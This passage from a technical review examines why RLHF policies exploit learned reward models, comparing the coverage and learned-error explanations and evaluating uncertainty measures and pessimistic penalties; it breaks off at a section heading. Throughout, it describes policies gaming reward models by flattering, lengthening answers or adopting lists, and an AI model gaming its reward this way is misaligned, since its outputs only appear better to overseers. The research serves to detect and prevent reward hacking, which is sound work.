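The declines that Gao and colleagues observed can't come from human error, because a gold model's labels are correct by design. Reward hacking therefore doesn't require mistaken judges, but the experiment can't measure how much of the reward hacking in deployed systems comes from judges' mistakes. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and mention judges who choose a response that only appears to match what they wanted. If the gold model itself preferred flattery, a policy that learned to flatter would count as improved.

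The design also doesn't separate two other causes, limited data and misspecification. Every reward model had at most half as many parameters as the gold model, so it may have been unable to reproduce the gold model's scores even with unlimited data. Adding comparisons helped, which suggests that limited data was part of the problem. Misspecification may have contributed too, since adding parameters also helped, but larger models also tend to generalize better from the same data.

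A gold model can also make extrapolation errors. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used it to rate stories written by language models, and they warn that its agreement with votes on human stories doesn't establish that its preferences are reliable on model-written ones. A fall in the gold rating could partly reflect the gold model's mistakes. Conversely, if the gold model and the smaller reward models share a mistake, the experiment will miss any reward hacking that exploits it.

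### Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and responses

Testing a reward model on text unlike its training data is a more direct check. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues did this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). They took an OpenAssistant reward model trained to compare English summaries and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The last column gives the calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and how often they are right.

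| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did more damage than unfamiliar prompts. This matters because optimization changes the responses and leaves the prompts alone.

LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. When they changed a few words in the responses, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, which left the reward model overconfident. When they changed most words, confidence fell too, and the model became better calibrated than on normal text. A policy that gradually leaves the data would pass through the overconfident region first. But the researchers say random word changes don't represent any real shift, and the original label may no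 longer be right for a badly scrambled response.

These results support the premise that reward models are less accurate away from their data, but the drop is modest. A model that is right on 64% of pairs is still well above chance, and training a policy on it needn't make the policy worse. However, optimization tends to pick out responses that the model overrates, and translation doesn't. The model could therefore be much more accurate on translated text than on the responses a policy learns to write.

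How the reward model is trained also affects its errors on unfamiliar text. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a gold model and four kinds of test set, which combined familiar or new prompts with responses from familiar or new language models. They attribute poor generalization to Bradley-Terry training, which makes the size of the reward model's internal representations vary too much and so gives some responses extreme scores. They added a penalty that keeps the scores in each training batch summing to about zero, which improved accuracy in all four settings without any new comparisons. In a separate test with reward models of 8 billion parameters, the resulting policy's responses were 40% shorter and won 7% more often on a standard chatbot benchmark.

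### Frozen reward models and moving policies

The most direct test of the coverage view is to keep the reward model fixed and measure its errors on the policy's responses throughout training. Recent experiments of this kind have had mixed results.

Raychev and colleagues trained judge models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on human-written stories labelled by their gold model. The judges then compared pairs of stories written by policies, which learned from the judges' choices. The policies' stories all differed from the judges' training data in that a language model had written them, but the policies still improved at first. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before deciding, the policy reached a gold rating of 803 on the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their wins and losses, then fell to 501 by step 460.

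That judge agreed with the gold model on 83% of human-written pairs. An untrained version agreed on only 60%, yet the policy trained with it ended with a slightly higher rating, 542. Judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate on the human-written pairs, but their policies reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. At 4 billion parameters, their peak rating was 961. The two kinds of judge learned from the same stories, so policies trained with judges that had the same data coverage ended up with very different ratings. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods.

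In mathematics, an answer key provides the true reward, so a gold model isn't needed. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct as the reward, and compared it with the answer key on all 25,600 answers that a 1.7-billion-parameter policy wrote during training. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed between 4 and 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. The answers became longer, but their length didn't earn extra reward. The policy therefore changed without reward hacking, though 100 steps is a short run. In 57% of the groups of eight answers to the same problem, the answers were all right or all wrong, so the policy could learn almost nothing from the reward in those groups and perhaps had little to exploit.

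The most revealing experiment is in *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained a critic on about 560,000 mathematical answers that a program had marked right or wrong. A critic is a network, often trained alongside the policy, that predicts the policy's eventual reward. The paper then froze the critic and used its predictions as the policy's only reward, with no KL penalty to limit how far the policy moved from its starting point.

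The critic was biased against long answers. Among equally correct answers to the same problem, its score had a correlation of −0.43 with length. A policy trained on the raw score stopped reasoning. When Li and colleagues corrected the score for length, the policy at first did better than one trained with the marking program, but then lost that advantage. It could still raise its score by exploiting any remaining bias, in either direction. Finally, they converted the corrected score to pass or fail. The policy could no longer gain by raising a passing score further, and it matched a policy trained in the ordinary way with the marking program.

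The critic and its training data were the same in all of these runs, but only some of them ended in reward hacking. Li and colleagues had also measured the length bias on answers from the initial policy. The policy leaving the data therefore can't be the only cause of reward hacking. It may still have made the outcome worse, since the policy that stopped reasoning probably wrote answers that were rare in the critic's training data. The critic's coverage was also unusually good. It was trained on answers from hundreds of steps of the same run that produced the initial policy, including 100 steps after the initial policy. On answers from that run, it scored a randomly chosen right answer above a wrong one 94% of the time for an early policy and 96% for a late one.

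### When unlimited data still gives the wrong fit

The coverage view and the learned-error view can both be right about the same error. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain how. A reward model that can't represent the true reward has to compromise, and the best compromise depends on which responses are common. Training on the old policy's responses finds the parameters θ<sub>old</sub> that minimize the average loss on those responses. For a new policy, some other parameters θ<sub>new</sub> would minimize the loss. By definition,

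$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{new}})$$

where *L*<sub>new</sub> is the average loss on comparisons between the new policy's responses. If the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, the same parameters are best for both policies, and enough data from the old policy closes the gap. (The old policy must give every response some probability, as language models do.) Under misspecification, the gap generally remains however much data the old policy supplies.

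The earlier example of short, medium and long answers shows how large the effect can be. The answers have true rewards of 0, 2 and 1, and the reward model can only add or subtract the same amount for each step up in length. Suppose the reference policy writes 45% short, 45% medium and 10% long answers, and accurate judges compare an unlimited number of random pairs. Most pairs of different lengths are then short against medium, where the longer answer is better, so the reward model learns to add 0.94 for each step. The table shows what happens as the KL penalty weakens and the policy follows this reward further. Accuracy is the share of pairs of different lengths, both written by the current policy, that the reward model ranks correctly.

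| KL penalty weight β | Short / medium / long | Learned reward | True reward | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 45% / 45% / 10% | 0.61 | 1.00 | 85% |
| 1 | 20% / 51% / 29% | 1.03 | 1.31 | 52% |
| 0.7 | 12% / 47% / 40% | 1.21 | 1.35 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 6% / 38% / 56% | 1.42 | 1.32 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0% / 4% / 96% | 1.85 | 1.04 | 1% |

The true reward shows the familiar rise and fall, even though the judges are accurate and long answers have unlimited comparisons. The reward model misranked pairs of medium and long answers from the start, but these were only 15% of pairs. As the policy stops producing short answers, they become nearly all of them. If the judges instead compared pairs from the last policy in the table, the reward model would learn to prefer shorter answers. It would rank 99% of that policy's pairs correctly, but it would wrongly give short answers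 the highest reward.

The example also shows that accuracy and true reward don't have to fall together. With β = 0.7, the reward model ranks only 36% of pairs correctly, but the true reward is near its peak because the policy has stopped producing most of the worst answers.

Ackermann and colleagues illustrate their argument with a problem in which an action is a point on a square. The true reward has many small hills and valleys, and the reward model is a neural network with four hidden units, far too few to reproduce them. The initial policy picks points around the centre. At first the reward model ranks the policy's points accurately, but its accuracy drops quickly as the policy moves, and the true reward rises and then falls.

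They then refitted the same small network to the same comparisons, giving more weight to those that resembled the policy's current choices. The new reward model was more accurate near the current policy, and after two such corrections the policy came close to the best possible reward. The corrections used no new labels, so the original comparisons must have contained enough information about the region the policy had moved to, and the first reward model had given that information too little weight.

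A developer might blame this failure on thin coverage and collect more comparisons from the old policy, which wouldn't help, or might check only for learned errors, find few among ordinary responses, and conclude that the reward model was safe. The argument shows that a gap can persist, but not that it is large. Ackermann and colleagues plausibly assume that a reward model generally can't represent human preferences exactly, but a network with billions of parameters may come close enough for the gap to be small.

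### What benchmarks predict about overoptimization

Developers usually judge reward models by their accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, so its accuracy on other outputs can be misleading. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that ranking accuracy counts every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, although errors differ in how they affect training.

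Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested how well 16 kinds of benchmark predict overoptimization in mathematics. Each benchmark checks whether a reward model scores correct solutions above incorrect ones. The researchers ran best-of-N with N up to 1,024 for 14 public reward models and plotted the learned reward and the share of correct answers. They measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the correct-answer curve, then calculated how much of the variation in this measure across the 14 models each benchmark explained. The table shows some of the results for two policies, one specialized in mathematics and one general.

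| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Explained, mathematics policy | Explained, general policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, by a person | One, by GPT-4 before preference training | 3% | 1% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by GPT-4 before preference training | 18% | 12% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by a randomly chosen model | 82% | 60% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o solution in different styles | 21% | 7% |
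| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, by randomly chosen models | 92% | 74% |
| Three, by randomly chosen models | Three, by randomly chosen models | 94% | 84% |

The design in the first row, which the popular benchmark RewardBench uses for mathematics, predicted almost nothing. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens, about half the length of the machine-written ones, and the incorrect solutions tended to be wordy. A reward model could therefore score well by relying on superficial differences, a learned error that the benchmark doesn't penalize.

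The comparison between three styles and three models is the most useful for the coverage question. Both designs pair one correct solution with three incorrect ones, but drawing the incorrect ones from different models raised the explained variation from 21% to 92%. So a reward model's accuracy across a wide range of responses predicts overoptimization much better than its accuracy on variants of one response. This fits the coverage view, because a reward model may do badly on kinds of solution that a narrow benchmark leaves out, but it fits the learned-error view equally well, because a varied benchmark exposes more of the wrong features that a reward model might rely on.

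Kim and colleagues caution against treating their own measure as the goal. One benchmark explained nearly 90% of the variation in overoptimization but 74% of the variation in how well policies performed after reinforcement learning. Another benchmark explained more than 83% of the variation in performance. The results also come from a field with clear right answers, so they are weak evidence about errors that human judges share with the reward model.

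### Comparing errors at equal scores

In most of these experiments, the policy's responses become less like the training data and also score higher as optimization proceeds, so a growing overestimate could come from either change. To separate the two, an experiment would have to compare responses with the same learned reward but different coverage.

Researchers could do this by deliberately creating gaps in the data. They could divide responses into kinds, such as topics or writing styles, then include only a few comparisons for a random half of the kinds and thousands for the rest. The split should be random because kinds that are naturally rare may also be harder to judge. After training a reward model, they would collect responses of every kind from policies at several stages of optimization and group them by learned reward. Within each group, they would measure how far the learned reward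 exceeds the true reward for each kind.

The coverage view predicts that thinly covered responses will be much more overrated than well-covered ones in the same group. The simplest version of the selection view, which assumes equally noisy scores, predicts that overestimates grow from one group to the next but don't depend on coverage within a group. If thin coverage makes scores noisier, coverage and selection both contribute to the overestimates. In the earlier example with unequal noise, a response that scores 2 would be overrated by 0.4 on average if its noise variance were 0.25, and by 1.5 if it were 3.

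Learned errors would appear as large overestimates among well-covered responses that share a feature, such as length or agreement with the user. Adding more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't reduce them. Repeating the experiment with a larger reward model would help show whether they come from limited capacity, because if they do, the larger model should make fewer of them. Errors in the labels would remain. Researchers would need a measure of true reward independent of the original judges to detect those, such as an answer key or experts with time to check the facts.

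## Can coverage be measured well enough to flag exploited responses?

If reward hacking comes mainly from thin coverage, developers could detect it without knowing the true reward by estimating how well the preference data cover each response and distrusting high scores where coverage is poor. This works only if the reward model's large errors fall on responses with poor measured coverage. Some measures describe the coverage of a whole policy, while others estimate uncertainty for each response.

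### Measures of a whole policy

KL divergence is the easiest measure to compute. It requires samples from the optimized policy and their probabilities under both that policy and the reference policy, which reinforcement learning with a KL penalty already computes. Developers can also predict it before training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far the ideal policy would move under a given penalty by scoring responses from the reference policy. About a thousand responses per prompt were usually enough, but a weak penalty requires more because a few high scores then dominate the estimate.

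A small KL divergence can hide a huge density ratio, as Song and colleagues warned, because a response that the optimized policy writes with probability *p* adds only *p* times the logarithm of its ratio. A KL divergence of *K* nats permits a ratio of about

$$e^{K/p}$$

With 5 nats, the ratio can reach *e*<sup>50</sup>, a number with 22 digits, for a response that makes up 10% of the policy's output, and *e*<sup>500</sup> for one that makes up 1%.

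KL divergence can also be large when nothing has gone wrong, because it adds up over the tokens of a response. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong et al., 2024) reports a KL divergence of 456.4 nats between two Google chat models, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it. An average of one nat per token would produce about that figure over a 456-token response.

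The largest density ratio would give a stronger guarantee, but finding it means checking every possible response, and a sample gives only a lower bound. The coverage coefficient can be estimated from the same samples as KL divergence, but the estimate can be far too low. In the heavy-tailed example from Kwa and colleagues, one policy has a coefficient of 1 billion because of responses it produces once in a million attempts. A sample of 1,000 responses would include none of these 99.9% of the time, and the estimate would then be close to 1.

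All three measures usually compare the optimized policy with the reference policy, which may not have generated the responses in the data. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proved that when it did not, reward hacking can occur even if the policy stays close to its starting point. The paper's example resembles the earlier one with three arms, where a bad option wins its only comparison. For about one dataset in ten, DPO and several related methods produce a policy whose reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy, however strong the penalty is.

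The policies in this example can't give any option a probability above 58%. If the initial policy chooses each option equally often, the largest density ratio is at most 1.7, the coverage coefficient 1.3 and the KL divergence 0.12 nats. None of these values would alarm a developer. Density ratios against the data could reveal the problem, but calculating them requires the probability that the data's source would write each response, which isn't available for human writers.

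### An average ratio above *e*<sup>25</sup>

Density ratios in real training runs are far too large for the earlier bounds to be useful. Ye and colleagues cite a plot from Bai and colleagues' 2022 work on training an Anthropic assistant, and put the average ratio above *e*<sup>25</sup>, or about 72 billion. (A KL divergence of 25 nats is enough to imply this, because the average ratio is never smaller than *e* raised to the KL divergence.)

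The earlier bound on the average error was √(*C*ε²). If the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's responses, ε, is 0.1 and the coefficient *C* is 72 billion, the bound on the optimized policy's responses is about 27,000. When rewards run from 0 to 1, the error can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is uninformative.

Yet the training helped. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of the comparisons and optimized a policy against one of them. The policy improved according to both, although their scores diverged as it moved away from its starting point. The second reward model may have shared some of the first one's mistakes, but the result is hard to explain unless reward models generalize between responses. A useful measure of coverage must account for this generalization.

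Ye and colleagues define a coefficient that compares each preference model's error on the new policy's responses with its error on the data, across all the models the learner could have chosen. The coefficient is small if no model that fits the data well is badly wrong about the new responses, even when density ratios are enormous. It has a simple form when the reward is a weighted sum of features. For neural networks, Ye and colleagues can't calculate this kind of uncertainty exactly, so they use heuristics.

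### Distance in feature space

Xiong and colleagues use this simple case to give each response an uncertainty:

$$u(y) = \sqrt{(\phi(y)-\bar\phi)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(y)-\bar\phi)}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{pairs}} (\phi(A)-\phi(B))(\phi(A)-\phi(B))^\top$$

Here φ(*y*) lists the response's features, φ̄ is usually their average for the reference policy, and λ is a small constant. The matrix Σ measures how much compared responses differed in each direction of feature space. Its inverse shrinks distances in directions where many pairs differed a lot, because judges' choices have already shown how those features affect the reward.

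Suppose the only features are length and tone, and judges have compared 1,000 pairs. The lengths in a typical pair differ by 1 unit, but the tones differ by only 0.05. If λ = 1 and the differences in length are unrelated to the differences in tone, Σ has the entry 1 + 1,000 × 1² = 1,001 for length and 1 + 1,000 × 0.05² = 3.5 for tone.

| Response | Difference from average in length | Difference from average in tone | Ordinary distance | Weighted distance |
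|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very long, usual tone | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Usual length, flattering | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Very long and flattering | 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.54 |

The flattering answer is half as far from the average as the long one, but its uncertainty is more than eight times as high. Even with 10,000 such comparisons, its uncertainty would still be 0.20, because the data would vary little in tone.

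This distance takes little compute to calculate. A reward model with 4,096 features in its last layer needs one pass over its training data and a matrix of about 17 million numbers. But the distance is more useful for ranking responses than for predicting the size of an error. Xiong and colleagues' guarantee bounds the error by the distance times a factor that grows with the square root of the number of features. With 4,096 features and rewards between −1 and 1, that factor is around 300, so even a distance of 0.06 would permit an error of about 20.

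The coverage estimate also depends on how the matrix is built. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) sums over the features of individual responses instead of the differences within pairs. If tone varies from prompt to prompt but both responses to each prompt have the same tone, this matrix would suggest good coverage of tone even though no judge has chosen between two tones.

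### Ensemble disagreement and Bayesian estimates

Ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). The members differ in their random seeds and sometimes train on different resamples of the data. Training and running five full models takes about five times as much compute as one. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), the members instead share one large network and have separate final layers, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. They were trained identically but still disagreed about the same pairs of responses.

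Raw scores can exaggerate disagreement between ensemble members. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model is arbitrary, so members may give very different scores and still agree about every comparison. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. Another solution is to measure how much the members disagree about the difference between two responses' scores.

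*RewardUQ* also lists two measures that don't track coverage. Some reward models predict a variance for each score, which captures disagreement among judges. Others treat a small difference between two scores as uncertainty about which response is better, but two thoroughly tested responses can also score similarly because they are equally good.

Bayesian methods estimate a range of plausible parameters instead of a single best fit. The Laplace approximation does this after ordinary training by measuring how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it only to the reward model's last layer, which has about 512 parameters, so this adds little computation.

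*On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the last-layer version is equivalent to Bayesian linear regression on the network's final features. In that regression, a prediction's variance is proportional to the squared feature distance. With Bradley-Terry comparisons, the only change is that each pair is weighted in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of the judge's choice. A pair predicted at 50% has a weight of 0.25, and a pair predicted at 99% has a weight of about 0.01.

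Last-layer Bayesian estimates miss mostly the same errors as feature distance because both treat the features as known and don't account for the possibility that the network learned the wrong ones. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) partly addresses this with a version of the Bayesian estimate that includes small sets of trainable parameters added inside the network.

### Calibrated intervals

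A different approach is to give each response a range that should contain its true rating, then check on separate data how often it does. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict many quantiles of a response's rating, such as the 10th, 20th and 30th percentiles, and sets aside 20% of the training data for calibration.

For each response in this calibration set, they take the narrowest gap between neighbouring quantiles, then the narrowest run of two adjacent gaps, and so on until the run includes the actual rating. They then pick the number of gaps that is enough for about 90% of the calibration responses. For a new response, the narrowest run of that many gaps is its interval, and the interval's width is its uncertainty. The method needs only one model, but it requires numerical ratings instead of comparisons.

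Pan and colleagues tested whether scores with narrow intervals are more accurate. The table shows each method's mean squared error on the half of each test set where its uncertainty was lowest, alongside an ordinary model's error on a random half.

| Dataset | Ordinary model, random half | Ensemble | Best of 11 other methods | Calibrated intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
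| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

The intervals did best on all three datasets, though narrowly on two. Each method also makes its own predictions, so part of the advantage could come from better scores instead of better estimates of uncertainty.

The bigger limitation is that the test responses came from the same datasets as the training responses. Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking in their abstract, but their experiments include no policy training, and they warn that severe distribution shift could make the intervals unreliable.

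The 90% guarantee is an average over responses like those in the calibration set. Suppose 2% of those responses are flattering and their intervals never contain the true rating, while the intervals for other responses contain it 91.8% of the time, which gives an overall rate of 90%. If optimization raises the share of flattering responses to 32%, as in the earlier example, the overall rate falls to 62%, although no interval has changed. A wide interval can also mean that raters disagree about a response, rather than that data on it is scarce.

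### Does high uncertainty coincide with error?

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran an early direct test. They trained one reward model, the oracle, on a full set of human comparisons of Reddit summaries, and used its predictions to generate new labels. They then trained ensembles on part of this data. Because they knew the probability of each label, they could measure each ensemble's error separately from the randomness in the labels.

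Disagreement among ensemble members weakly predicted error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement in even the largest ensemble explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Using disagreement to choose which pairs to label worked no better than choosing them at random.

The ensemble's predicted probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated, so choices predicted with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. A reward model's probabilities can therefore give an accurate overall error rate without showing which predictions are wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they had fine-tuned all of them from the same pretrained language model. The models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, so the exact correlations may not apply to current models.

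### Mistakes that ensemble members share

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether more varied ensemble members would help. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size.

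The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, and each scored the other's pick much lower. Models that shared a pretraining seed tended to overrate the same responses.

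During reinforcement learning, reward models' rankings of the policy's responses increasingly diverged, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the reward models had different pretraining seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, which fits the coverage view, but selection could also explain some of it. In the earlier model with equally noisy scores, the winner of best-of-1,000 is overrated by 2.29 on average, and a second reward model with independent noise would not share that overestimate. The rankings could also diverge because the policy's responses become more alike in quality. If noise and quality each have a variance of 1, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. If the variance in quality falls to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.2, even though neither model has become less accurate.

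Averaging scores across reward models worked better when the models had different pretraining seeds. Among the largest models, selecting summaries by the average score of five with different pretraining seeds gave a win rate of 90% against the initial policy, compared with 87.3% for five that shared a pretraining seed and 85.3% for single models.

However, even the more varied ensembles missed five kinds of reward hacking:

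- Assistants put about half of their answers in list form, compared with 8% of the answers in the comparison data.
- Policies trained to write good summaries doubled their length.
- The same policies copied about twice as much text from the original posts.
- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote much shorter summaries.
- Those summaries also left out more of the numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles often underestimate uncertainty far from the training data because all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way. This is plausible for the summaries that doubled in length, and a measure based on distance might have flagged them. It is less convincing for lists, because the reward models had seen roughly 3,500 of them in training (8% of the responses in about 22,000 pairs). Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so judges showed no overall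 preference for them. The reward models seem to have learned the same unjustified preference for lists despite plenty of examples.

A theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows why adding members to an ensemble can't remove a bias they all share. If the members' errors are independent and average zero, a policy trained on the ensemble's average score approaches the ideal policy as the ensemble grows. If the members share a bias, the policy instead approaches the ideal policy for the biased reward. Suppose every member overrates a response by 1 point, plus an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.3. However many members there are, their disagreement stays near 0.3 and doesn't reflect the shared 1-point error.

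### Tests from 2024 to 2026

Some later studies report better results with distance. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* found that uncertainty computed from the last layer tracked the gap between learned and true reward and signalled overoptimization. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measured distance inside a reward model designed to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences. Across 15 datasets and four language models, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were much further from the norm than the policy's other responses.

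This is good evidence that distance can detect conspicuous reward hacking. It is weaker evidence for subtle cases, because GPT-4 decided which responses counted as hacking. If a persuasive wrong answer fooled both GPT-4 and the reward model, the study would class it as normal.

Another problem is that a reward model's uncertainty and error may both rise over a training run, yet the uncertainty may still fail to identify the exploited responses at any particular stage. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) found a similar effect in world models, which predict how a physical scene will change. An ensemble's disagreement and error both increased as it predicted further ahead. When all the predictions were pooled, the number of steps ahead ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

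Among predictions at the same step, disagreement did contain some information about error. For predictions one step ahead on familiar data, its rank correlation with error was 0.56. It also identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80, meaning that a prediction in that quarter had higher disagreement than one outside it 80% of the time. Disagreement ranked errors less well for predictions further ahead.

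World models don't learn from human judges, so these figures may not carry over to reward models. But even an AUROC of 0.80 would often be too low for flagging individual responses. If uncertainty is normally distributed with the same spread for exploited and normal responses, a threshold that flags 20% of the normal ones catches 64% of the exploited ones. If 2% of all responses are exploited, only 6% of the flagged ones will be exploited. That share rises to 60% if 32% of all responses are exploited. This detector would be more useful for noticing that a policy has gone wrong than for finding the first bad responses.

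### Errors the measures catch and miss

Measures of single responses are best at catching errors caused by a few unlucky comparisons. In the earlier three-arm example, judges compared arms 1 and 2 a thousand times and arms 1 and 3 once. With λ = 1, the weighted distance is 0.03 between arms 1 and 2 but 0.77 between arms 1 and 3. A developer would therefore know to distrust arm 3's score, even if it was the highest. Feature distance can also catch extrapolation along a feature that barely varied in the data, such as tone in the two-feature example, if the reward model represents that feature. Ensembles catch it only if their members extrapolate differently.

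No measure of data coverage can detect the judges' own errors. In the earlier example of judges who favour agreement with mistaken users, the standard error after 10,000 comparisons is only 0.02, but the fitted reward difference is wrong by 1.41.

The same happens if the reward model can't represent the true reward or never receives the information it needs. All the members of an ensemble can then give the same wrong score. When every score is equally noisy, the measures assign the same uncertainty to every response, so they can't identify the top-scoring response as overrated, although an independently trained reward model might.

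High uncertainty also doesn't indicate whether the reward model overrates or underrates a response. Rashidinejad and Tian show that an unlucky comparison can make a good but thinly covered response look bad, and training may then make the policy worse by suppressing that response. A coverage measure would flag this response along with overrated ones. Flagging only responses with both high uncertainty and a high learned reward narrows the search, but some of these will be real improvements whose reward the model has extrapolated correctly.

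## Does penalizing thinly covered responses prevent reward hacking?

A developer can lower the scores of uncertain responses before training the policy, instead of only flagging them. Researchers call this pessimism. A response then scores highly only if the reward model rates it highly and there is enough data to trust the rating. If thin coverage causes most reward hacking, penalizing thinly covered responses should prevent most of it.

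### How a cautious score limits the loss

Suppose a developer knows, for each response *y*, a number *u*(*y*) at least as large as the reward model's error on it. The cautious score *r̂*(*y*) − *u*(*y*) then never exceeds the true reward, and it is never more than 2*u*(*y*) below it. (Because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model is arbitrary, the score and its uncertainty must both refer to the difference from some fixed baseline.)

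The earlier decomposition split the loss into an underestimate on the comparator, the comparator's lead in learned reward and an overestimate on the trained policy. If the policy trains successfully on the cautious score, the overestimate is zero or negative, and so is the comparator's lead. Only the underestimate on the comparator remains:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[r^* - (\hat r - u)] \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[u]$$

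The bound doesn't depend on how well the data covers the trained policy. If the uncertainty on the comparator's responses averages 0.1, the loss is at most 0.2, even if the reward model overrates some unfamiliar response by 100 points.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved a version for multi-step problems. They call the overestimate on the trained policy "spurious correlation", because an irrelevant action may have done well by chance in the few recorded cases. Pessimism removes this part of the loss, but they prove that no algorithm can remove the rest, which depends on how well the data covers the best policy. Their penalty is the negative of the bonus that exploring agents receive for trying unfamiliar actions.

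In one-step problems with a finite number of states, part of the loss comes from states where the comparator's action never appears in the data. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) bounds this part by 4*SC*/(9*N*), for *S* states, *N* data points and rewards between 0 and 1. *C* is the largest ratio between how often a state occurs in use and how often the data contains that state together with the comparator's action. With 100 states, a ratio of 2 and 1,000 data points, the bound is about 0.09.

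In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study rewards learned from human comparisons and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. They show that, for any number of comparisons, there is a problem on which a policy that maximizes the ordinary fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average. The three-arm example from their later work shows how one unlucky comparison can cause such a failure. Under the same coverage condition, a pessimistic policy's loss shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as much data halves it.

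These guarantees require *u* to be at least as large as the error. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that the cautious estimates are lower bounds with high probability only if the uncertainty exceeds the estimation error with high probability. Nobody can compute such a *u* exactly for a large neural network trained on human choices, so practical methods use substitutes.

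### The KL penalty as early stopping

The simplest substitute is the KL penalty that most developers already use, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that this kind of regularization can serve as pessimism. The evidence from Gao and colleagues is discouraging. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using KL penalties of several strengths. Penalized runs stopped improving sooner, but at any given KL divergence from the initial policy, their true reward was the same as that of an unpenalized run.

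The penalty therefore worked like early stopping. It also raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence without raising the true reward, so the gap between the two widened. Gao and colleagues turned the penalty off in all their other experiments, though they caution that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Early stopping can still prevent a collapse. But the penalty didn't raise the true reward at a given KL divergence, as it should have if it had steered the policy away from the responses that the reward model overrated. Thin coverage may not be the problem, or KL divergence may measure coverage badly, since the logarithm compresses the large density ratios that matter most.

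### Penalizing the coverage coefficient

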